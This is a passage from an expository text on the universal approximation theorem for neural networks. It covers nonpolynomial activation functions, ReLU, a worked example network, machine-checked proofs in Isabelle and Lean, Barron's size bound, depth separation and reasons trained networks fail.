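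Differentiating σ(wx + b) k times in w and setting w = 0 gives xᵏσ⁽ᵏ⁾(b), where σ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative of σ. A network with k + 1 units, whose weights are 0, h, 2h, …, kh, approximates this function of x as closely as desired if h is small enough. If σ⁽ᵏ⁾(b) is not zero, dividing the output weights by it gives an approximation of xᵏ. Such a b exists for every k if σ is not a polynomial, because a function whose k-th derivative is zero everywhere is a polynomial of degree less than k. Sum networks can therefore approximate every power of x, and so every polynomial. By Weierstrass's theorem, they can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded interval.

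For the logistic function, the third derivative at 0 is −1/8. With h = 0.1 and weights placed symmetrically around 0, this leads to the network

G(x) = −4000σ(0.2x) + 8000σ(0.1x) − 8000σ(−0.1x) + 4000σ(−0.2x),

which is within about 0.005 of x³ everywhere on [−1, 1].

A bias of 1 works for every power of x. Each derivative of the logistic function σ is a nonzero polynomial in σ with integer coefficients, and σ(1) = e/(1 + e) cannot be a root of such a polynomial because e is transcendental. A bias of 0 does not work for x², because the second derivative of σ is zero there. Pinkus cites a theorem that every smooth function that is not a polynomial has a point where none of its derivatives is zero.

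The biases are essential. Leshno and colleagues give the example of σ(t) = sin t. Without biases, every network with this activation is an odd function, so it is 0 at x = 0 and differs from cos x by 1 there. In the derivative argument, leaving out the biases fixes b at 0, where all even derivatives of the sine are zero, so the argument yields only odd powers of x.

This proof uses weights close to 0, so it depends only on σ near the bias b, whereas the 1989 proofs use large weights and depend mostly on the limits of σ at infinity. Pinkus proves that the networks are dense even if the biases are restricted to one open interval and the weights inside the units to a sequence tending to 0, provided that σ is smooth and not a polynomial on that interval. He adds that it would be wrong to recommend such restrictions in practice. One difficulty appears in the network for x³, where at x = 1 four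 terms with absolute values between about 1,800 and 4,200 nearly cancel, leaving 0.995.

### From one input to several

With several inputs, the same argument produces powers of u·x for any direction u. These are enough to build products of different inputs, since x₁x₂ is half of (x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂². More generally, weighted sums of the powers (u·x)ᵏ include every polynomial whose terms all have degree k. The perpendicularity test from Cybenko's proof establishes this. With two inputs and k = 2, suppose that a linear functional L is zero for (u·x)² whatever u is. Expanding the square gives

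u₁²L(x₁²) + 2u₁u₂L(x₁x₂) + u₂²L(x₂²) = 0 for all u₁ and u₂.

This is possible only if L is zero on x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², and thus on all their weighted sums. The same argument works for any number of inputs and any k.

Let f be a continuous function on a compact set K. Polynomials in several variables are dense, so there are directions uᵢ and one-variable polynomials pᵢ such that the sum p₁(u₁·x) + … + p_r(u_r·x) is within ε/2 of f on K. The values of each uᵢ·x lie in a bounded interval, and some one-input network is within ε/(2r) of pᵢ on that interval. Substituting uᵢ·x for the input of each network and adding the r networks gives a sum network within ε of f on K.

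### Corners and jumps

If σ is continuous but not smooth, one can blur it. Let η be a smooth function that is zero outside a small interval and has area 1, and define

σ_η(t) = ∫ σ(t − y)η(y) dy.

The blurred function σ_η is smooth even where σ has a corner. The integral that defines σ_η can be approximated by a sum over a fine grid of values of y, where each grid point contributes a shifted copy of σ. Networks built from σ can therefore approximate anything that networks built from σ_η can.

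Pinkus completes the proof by contradiction. Suppose that sum networks with activation function σ cannot approximate some power xᵏ. Then networks with σ_η cannot approximate it either. By the derivative argument, the k-th derivative of every σ_η is zero, so every σ_η is a polynomial of degree less than k. As η becomes narrower, σ_η tends to σ uniformly on bounded intervals. A limit of polynomials of degree less than k is also a polynomial, which contradicts the assumption that σ is not one.

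Leshno and colleagues also allow discontinuous activation functions, provided that σ is bounded on every bounded interval and the closure of its set of discontinuities (the discontinuities and the points they approach) has length zero. Sum networks are then dense if and only if no polynomial equals σ everywhere outside a set of length zero.

The second condition excludes some functions that the 1989 theorem covers. A squashing function can jump at every rational number, and the closure of the rational numbers is the whole line. Pinkus includes such functions by requiring only that the set of discontinuities have length zero. He notes that some such condition is necessary, because a discontinuous function can fail to give universal approximation even if it is not a polynomial.

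Pinkus, who co-wrote the 1993 paper, later pointed out that work Laurent Schwartz published in 1944 already essentially contained the condition for continuous functions.

### ReLU

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function R(t) = max(0, t). *Neural Network with Unbounded Activation Functions is Universal Approximator* (2015) describes it as a new building block of deep networks that replaced traditional bounded activation functions. Because R grows without limit, it is neither sigmoidal nor a squashing function, so neither 1989 theorem applies to it directly.

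The 1993 theorem does apply, because R is not a polynomial. A polynomial that is 0 for all negative t is 0 everywhere, but R(1) = 1. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) uses the same argument for a new activation function that is zero up to a certain point, then quadratic, then linear.

The 1989 theorems are enough with one extra step. The difference

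R(t) − R(t − 1)

is the ramp, one of the squashing functions that Hornik and colleagues list. It is also continuous, so both theorems cover it. In a ramp network, one can replace each unit with output weight α by

αR(w·x + b) − αR(w·x + b − 1)

without changing the output at all. A network of N ramp units thus becomes a network of at most 2N ReLU units, still with one hidden layer. Where one ramp begins at the point where another ends, two of the ReLU units merge. A tent function, for example, is the difference of two ramps but needs only three ReLU units: R(t) − 2R(t − 1) + R(t − 2).

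Berzal uses the same device to apply Funahashi's theorem to ReLU, but prints the difference as R(t − 1) − R(t). The sign should be reversed, because the theorem requires an increasing function and this one falls from 0 to −1.

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White's 1989 remark about activation functions whose sum networks can approximate a squashing function therefore covers ReLU, although they did not mention it. *Neural Network with Unbounded Activation Functions is Universal Approximator* suggests that Mhaskar and Micchelli, in 1992, were the first to prove universality for unbounded activation functions of this kind. But Pinkus lists a 1990 paper by Stinchcombe and White that covers piecewise linear functions with at least one corner, which include ReLU.

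For L^p distance on the whole space, Hornik points out that an unbounded unit's average may be infinite if very large inputs are too common. Under the Cauchy distribution, for example, the average of R(x) is infinite. The ramp networks remain bounded, however, and are dense by themselves.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) turns ReLU into a squashing function in another way, as R(1 − R(−t)). Nesting one ReLU inside another takes two hidden layers, which the paper's setting allows. The paper applies the same formula to several related functions, including softplus, ln(1 + eᵗ).

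The difference of two shifted copies also works for softplus, and it needs only one hidden layer. The slope of softplus increases from 0 to 1, so the difference also increases from 0 to 1 and is a squashing function. For GELU, which multiplies t by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t, the difference has limits 0 and 1 but is not monotone, because it reaches about 1.11 at t = 2 and then falls back towards 1. It is therefore not a squashing function, but it is continuous and sigmoidal, so Cybenko's theorem applies.

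## How large must the network be, and can it be written down?

For a simple enough target, one can work through every step of Hornik, Stinchcombe and White's proof by hand and get a finished network. One such target is f(x₁, x₂) = cos(πx₁)cos(πx₂) on the unit square, with a tolerance of 0.1. This function equals 1 at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), −1 at the other two corners, and 0 along the lines x₁ = 1/2 and x₂ = 1/2.

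### A network with 320 hidden units

The product formula for cosines gives

f(x₁, x₂) = ½ cos(π(x₁ − x₂)) + ½ cos(π(x₁ + x₂)).

On the square, x₁ − x₂ runs from −1 to 1 and x₁ + x₂ from 0 to 2, so each cosine goes through one full wave. Two copies of the cosine squasher F reproduce each wave, up to a constant:

½ cos(π(x₁ − x₂)) = F(π(x₁ − x₂) + π/2) − F(π(x₁ − x₂) − π/2) − ½

½ cos(π(x₁ + x₂)) = ½ − F(π(x₁ + x₂) − π/2) + F(π(x₁ + x₂) − 3π/2)

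The constants cancel when we add the two lines, which leaves

f(x₁, x₂) = F(π(x₁ − x₂) + π/2) − F(π(x₁ − x₂) − π/2) − F(π(x₁ + x₂) − π/2) + F(π(x₁ + x₂) − 3π/2).

This is exact everywhere on the square. At (0.25, 0), for example, the four copies equal 1, 0.14645, 0.14645 and 0, which gives 0.7071, the cosine of π/4.

A staircase of logistic units now replaces each F. If every staircase stays within δ = 0.025 of its F, the four together stay within 0.1 of f. The staircase lemma bounds the error of each one by 2/Q + δ/(2Q), where Q is the number of levels. The bound is 0.02516 for Q = 80, which is too large, and 0.02485 for Q = 81, so 81 levels are enough, and each staircase has 80 units. The lemma also requires σ(−M) to be below δ/(2Q) = 0.000154, and M = 8.78 satisfies this. The network has 4 × 80 = 320 hidden units, and its error is less than 4 × 0.02485 = 0.0994.

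Every weight has a formula. Halfway up, F rises from 40/81 to 41/81 as t goes from −0.01235 to 0.01235. The argument of the corresponding unit has to go from −8.78 to 8.78 over the same stretch, so the unit is σ(711t). In the first staircase t stands for π(x₁ − x₂) + π/2, and this unit contributes

(1/81) σ(2234x₁ − 2234x₂ + 1117)

to the output. The other 319 units have the same form, with output weights of 1/81 or −1/81.

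The largest error on the square is about 0.020, near the point (0.91, 1), well below the guaranteed bound of 0.1. All four staircases lag slightly behind F, but two have positive signs and two have negative signs, so the lags partly cancel.

A much smaller network also meets the tolerance. A logistic unit already resembles F, and σ(2.39t) differs from F(t) by less than 0.03 everywhere. Putting one such unit in place of each staircase gives

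G(x₁, x₂) = σ(7.5(x₁ − x₂) + 3.75) − σ(7.5(x₁ − x₂) − 3.75) − σ(7.5(x₁ + x₂) − 3.75) + σ(7.5(x₁ + x₂) − 11.25).

Its largest error on the square is about 0.073.

| Point | Target | 320 units | 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.988 | 0.931 |
| (0.25, 0) | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| (0.3, 0.6) | −0.182 | −0.185 | −0.126 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.91, 1) | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.900 |

The proof therefore uses 80 times as many units as this target needs at this tolerance, because the staircase has to work for every squashing function, including the hard threshold, and cannot rely on the shape of any particular one. For a tolerance of 0.01, the same construction needs Q = 801 and 3,200 units.

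### Machine-checked proofs

The 1989 papers contain slips that readers had to repair, such as the false density claim in Cybenko's Lemma 1 and the wrong cosine formula in Hornik, Stinchcombe and White's appendix. A proof assistant, which is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, would have rejected both.

Bryant, Woodcock and Foster (2025), in *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function*, proved a universal approximation theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. It covers functions of one input on an interval [a, b]. The activation function σ can be any bounded sigmoidal function, continuous or not, which includes all those in the main theorems of both 1989 papers. The proof follows a 2013 construction by Danilo Costarelli and Renato Spigler. Divide [a, b] into m intervals of length h, with endpoints t₀ = a, t₁, …, t_m = b, and let

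G(x) = f(a) σ(λ(x − a + h)) + Σₖ [f(tₖ) − f(tₖ₋₁)] σ(λ(x − tₖ)), with k running from 1 to m.

The first unit switches on just to the left of the interval and supplies the starting value f(a). Each later unit adds the change in f over one small subinterval. All m + 1 units have the same steepness λ.

One error comes from units far from x, which are not quite at their limits 0 and 1. A larger λ reduces it. The other arises because up to two units near x may be partway through their rise, and because f itself varies between grid points. Shorter intervals reduce it. About two-thirds of the 1,350 lines of Isabelle code bound these two errors, partly because special cases need separate treatment. With a hard threshold, for instance, every term in one of the sums can be exactly 0, so an otherwise strict inequality becomes an equality.

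The proof also yields a sufficient number of units. Let A be a bound on |f| and B a bound on |σ|, and set η = ε/(A + 2B + 2). Find a δ such that moving x by less than δ changes f by less than η. It is then enough for m to exceed 3, 2(b − a)/δ and 1/η. For the logistic function, λ = ln(m − 1)/h is steep enough. Bryant and colleagues apply this to

f(x) = |x − 0.3| + 0.3 sin(6πx) + 0.2x(1 − x)

on [0, 1] with ε = 0.01. They obtain m = 6,925, so the network has 6,926 units, and λ is about 61,237.

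Bryant and colleagues consider it somewhat misleading to call universal approximation a merely existential claim, since a constructive proof gives such a recipe. Their objection is fair for one input, although the recipe uses more units than necessary there too. Mukherjee and Talukdar prove that if f never changes faster than L per unit of x, then L/ε threshold units, rounded up, are enough on [0, 1]. The example's slope is at most 6.855, so 686 threshold units achieve the same tolerance of 0.01.

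*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), a library for the proof assistant Lean, includes a machine-checked theorem for networks with several inputs and the activation function ReLU, R(t) = max(0, t). The theorem, *ReLU approximation on compact sets (nD)*, states that sum networks with ReLU units can uniformly approximate every continuous function on every compact set in n-dimensional space.

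The argument resembles the 1989 one, with powers in place of cosines. The Stone-Weierstrass theorem first reduces the problem to polynomials, which consist of products of inputs. A *polarization identity* then turns each product into a sum of powers. For three factors it is

uvz = (1/24) [(u + v + z)³ − (u + v − z)³ − (u − v + z)³ − (−u + v + z)³].

Each term on the right is the cube of a single weighted sum of the inputs, so a ReLU network with one input can approximate it. A product of d factors becomes a sum of 2^(d−1) powers, the same number of terms as for a product of d cosines.

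TorchLean handles the reduction to polynomials in a separate file, *Universal approximation (nD, Stone–Weierstrass, Tensor vectors)*. According to its description, this file does not prove the classical theorem of Cybenko and Hornik. The ReLU file covers the step from polynomials to networks, but only for ReLU. One could extend the result to sigmoids by approximating each ReLU unit with sigmoidal ones. The Isabelle theorem covers this step because a ReLU unit depends only on the number w·x + b. On paper, the TorchLean and Isabelle results together imply the theorem for n inputs and every bounded sigmoidal function. But they use different proof assistants, so one of them would have to be redone before a computer could check the whole argument.

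The Lean theorem for n inputs gives no bound on the number of units. For one input, TorchLean's *Universal approximation (1D, constructive)* covers functions whose rate of change stays below a fixed limit, and a companion file gives an explicit formula for the number of units in terms of that limit, the length of the interval and the tolerance. TorchLean's guide, *Approximation Theory*, also describes versions for computer arithmetic, in which the tolerance has to cover the ideal network's error, the error from rounding its weights and the error from rounding during the calculation.

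Another Lean project deals with the reduction from several inputs to one in the 1993 theorem on nonpolynomial activation functions. Leorasz (2025) announced a proof in *Ridge Function Approximation Theorem Formalization* that sums of functions of the form g(w·x) are dense on compact sets. Kim Morrison replied that the code was unusable as posted because Leorasz had not set it up as a project with a stated version of Lean's mathematics library.

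### Growth with the number of inputs

Neither 1989 paper limits the size of the network. Cybenko suspected that most problems would need astronomical numbers of units. Hornik and colleagues called the growth in the number of units needed as inputs are added the "scaling up" problem, and wrote that they had "neglected completely" this question.

With the method of the worked example, the number of terms grows rapidly with the number of inputs. With one input, a sum of waves with whole-number frequencies up to 10 has 21 terms: a constant, ten cosines and ten sines. With two inputs, each frequency is a pair of whole numbers from −10 to 10, and there are 21² = 441 terms. With ten inputs, there are 21¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10¹³. Even if one hidden unit could replace each wave, the network would have about 2 × 10¹⁴ adjustable numbers, which would take up about 800 terabytes at four bytes each.

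This count is the number of terms one method may use, and a particular target can need far fewer. The function in the worked example needed two cosines. A general result about network size has to specify which targets the networks must approximate. Andrew Barron, a statistician then at the University of Illinois, found a class of targets for which the number of units stays manageable.

### Barron's bound

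Suppose that f is a superposition of waves with amplitudes a(w),

f(x) = ∫ a(w) e^(iw·x) dw,

and let

C = ∫ |w| |a(w)| dw,

where |w| is the length of the frequency vector w. C is large if f contains strong waves of high frequency, so it measures how much f oscillates. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that if C is finite, then for every N there is a sum network G with N hidden units, plus a constant, such that

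∫ |f(x) − G(x)|² dμ(x) ≤ (2rC)²/N.

Here μ is any probability distribution on a ball of radius r around the origin, and σ is any bounded, measurable sigmoidal function. The bound is on the mean squared error, not the largest error. Doubling the number of units halves the bound, whatever the number of inputs.

Barron's proof, like Hornik, Stinchcombe and White's, replaces waves with steps and steps with sigmoids, but it adds an idea from statistics. Barron first writes f − f(0) as a weighted average of cosines, each shifted vertically so that it is 0 at the origin. He then approximates each cosine by steps whose absolute heights add up to at most 2rC. A weighted average of single steps, each of height 2rC or −2rC, can therefore approximate f − f(0) as closely as desired.

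If we draw N of these steps at random, using the weights as probabilities, and average them, the expected value at each x is f(x) − f(0), up to an error as small as desired. The variance is at most (2rC)²/N. This also bounds the mean squared error averaged over all draws, so at least one draw has a mean squared error no larger than that. We then replace the steps with steep sigmoids. Averaging random draws is also why an opinion poll's accuracy depends on the number of respondents and hardly at all on the size of the country.

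For a box with sides s₁, …, sₙ, 2rC becomes the sum over all inputs of sᵢ ∫ |wᵢ| |a(w)| dw. The function cos(πx₁)cos(πx₂) consists of four waves with frequencies (±π, ±π) and amplitudes of 1/4. On the unit square the sum is 2π, so the bound is (2π)²/N, or about 39.5/N. For a root-mean-square error of 0.1, or a mean squared error of 0.01, the bound requires 3,948 units. The staircase network gives a stronger guarantee with 320, and four units are enough. A network with no hidden units that outputs 0 already has a mean squared error of 1/4, which is lower than the bound for any network with fewer than 158 units.

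The bound is loose here because it has to hold for every function with the same constant and for every distribution of inputs, and because random sampling ignores the target's simple structure. The bound also decreases more slowly than necessary when there are few inputs. Barron notes that step functions achieve (rC/N)² with one input. But he also cites a result that, for the worst functions in the class, the mean squared error cannot decrease faster than (1/N)^(1 + 2/n) with n inputs. The exponent is 2 for two inputs, 1.2 for ten and 1.02 for a hundred, so there is little room for improvement with many inputs. According to Mukherjee and Talukdar, Makovoz achieved part of the possible improvement in 1996 by raising the exponent from 1 to 1 + 1/n.

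Barron's bound is most useful in comparison with methods that fix their N functions in advance and adjust only the output weights, as polynomial and Fourier approximations do. The 21¹⁰ waves in ten inputs, now taken as separate targets on the unit cube, are mutually perpendicular, meaning that the product of any two different waves averages to 0. So the fractions of the waves' mean squares that a fixed set of N functions can reproduce add up to at most N. To reduce the mean squared error for every wave to 0.01, the set must contain at least 98% as many functions as there are waves, about 1.6 × 10¹³.

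A network's hidden units can depend on the target. For any of these waves, Barron's bound guarantees the same accuracy with 39.5 million units. Each wave varies in only one direction, so Mukherjee and Talukdar's result for one input can be applied along that direction, and it shows that 6,284 threshold units are enough. For Barron's class as a whole, no fixed set of N functions can achieve a worst-case mean squared error of smaller order than (1/N)^(2/n). With ten inputs, reducing this lower bound a hundredfold takes 10¹⁰ times as many functions, while reducing Barron's bound for networks by the same factor takes at most 100 times as many units.

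The bound can still depend on the number of inputs, n, because C can grow with n. Barron points out that ordinary smoothness keeps C finite but does not prevent it from growing exponentially with n, in which case the bound requires exponentially many units. He lists many functions for which C grows only in proportion to n or the square root of n.

A moderate constant does not always make the bound useful either. For the product of ten cosines, cos(πx₁)cos(πx₂)…cos(πx₁₀), the bound on the mean squared error over the unit cube is (10π)²/N, or about 987/N. The function is close to 0 over most of the cube, so a network that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of only 1/1024. The bound is lower than this only when the network has more than a million units.

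### What a second layer can save

Some functions need far fewer units in a deep network than in one with a single hidden layer. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe an example from a 2016 paper by Matus Telgarsky, in which deep networks of fixed width efficiently represent functions that shallower networks need exponentially many units to represent.

A simple version uses the tent function T(x) = 2R(x) − 4R(x − 1/2), which needs two ReLU units. On [0, 1], T rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each further application of T doubles the number of peaks. After k applications, the graph alternates between 0 and 1 at 2ᵏ + 1 equally spaced points, and the network has k hidden layers with two units each.

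A sum network with N ReLU units has at most N + 1 straight pieces in its graph, because it has at most N corners. To stay within less than 1/2 of the sawtooth, the graph must cross the height 1/2 at least 2ᵏ times, and each piece can cross it only once, so the network needs at least 2ᵏ − 1 units. For k = 20, the deep network has 40 units, while a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 1,048,575.

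### What can cause a failure

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White concluded from their theorem that "any lack of success in applications must arise from" inadequate learning, too few hidden units or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. Logically, the list is nearly complete. If the target is a function of the inputs and the network is large enough, suitable weights exist, so a network that performs poorly must have the wrong weights. But "inadequate learning" then covers every reason for ending up with the wrong weights, and these reasons differ a great deal.

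First, the training method may fail to find weights that fit even the data it has. In the worked example we could write the weights down because we had a formula for the target. Training starts from examples and, if it uses back-propagation, follows the slopes of the error. The staircase units are so steep that an example contributes almost nothing to these slopes unless it is very close to a step. Where x₁ − x₂ is 0.01 from the middle of the step, the slope of σ in σ(2234x₁ − 2234x₂ + 1117) is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so an example there has practically no influence on the step's position. Huang and Lippmann had a milder form of this problem when back-propagation was slow to find the two patches they had already designed by hand.

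Barron made the search easier by showing that one can still achieve his bound by adding hidden units one at a time, optimising each new unit while keeping the weights and biases inside the earlier ones fixed. Each step is a smaller problem, but its error surface can still have many local minima. He wrote that the result avoids the curse of dimensionality in accuracy "but not in terms of computational complexity", and that no algorithm was known to produce accurate estimates for his class of functions in time that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

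A network can also fit all its training data and still be wrong elsewhere. By the exact-fit theorem of Hornik and colleagues, N hidden units can reproduce any values whatsoever at N points, including random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the network has captured the target. Mhaskar and colleagues, in their 2026 review, distinguish the average error on the training data, or *empirical risk*, from the average error on new data from the same source, or *generalization error*. If f(x) is the average label y for the input x, the mean squared generalization error of a network G splits into two parts:

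average of |y − G(x)|² = average of |y − f(x)|² + average of |f(x) − G(x)|².

The first part is noise, which no network can remove, and it corresponds to the third cause on the 1989 list. Universal approximation guarantees that some network makes the second part as small as desired, but a training method cannot calculate that part because f is unknown.

Suppose that each label equals f(x) plus independent noise with variance 0.04, so the lowest possible generalization error is 0.04. A staircase of threshold units that passes through all the labels has no training error. At a new input, however, its output includes the noise of a neighbouring training point, and the new label has noise of its own. With plenty of closely spaced data, the generalization error is about 0.08, twice the minimum, so learning was inadequate even though the network fit the training data perfectly.

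Adding hidden units is therefore not a remedy for every failure. Barron combined his bound with an estimate of the error from learning on m examples. For suitable sigmoids and a statistical method that limits the size of the weights, the total mean squared error is at most a constant multiple of

(2rC)²/N + (nN/m) log m.

The first term falls as N grows and the second rises, so the best number of units depends on the amount of data, growing roughly with the square root of m. Together the terms give only an upper bound on the error, and larger networks can do better than it suggests. Mhaskar and colleagues cite more recent studies in which models with enough parameters fit their training data exactly and still generalise well. They also write that it is often unclear how well a trained model will generalise, and attribute this partly to the small role of approximation theory in the foundations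 of machine learning.

A network can also fail on inputs unlike those in its training data. The tanh network trained on part of a sine wave levelled off outside that part, although the target was deterministic and the network had enough units to fit the data. One can call this inadequate learning too, but no method could have inferred the sine from those examples without some assumption about how the function continues.

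Hornik and colleagues also argued that the successes of neural networks were "not just flukes" but reflected universal approximation. The theorem removes one possible obstacle to success, but it cannot explain why networks outperform other methods, because polynomials are universal approximators too. *Mathematics of Data Science* similarly describes the approximation properties of shallow networks as relatively well understood, unlike many other aspects of deep learning.

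The theorem also does not guarantee anything about a particular trained network. The TorchLean guide contrasts it with a verification certificate, which bounds the outputs that one finished network can produce on one region of inputs. Such a certificate can establish that the network is safe to use on that region, even if nobody knows how training arrived at its weights.
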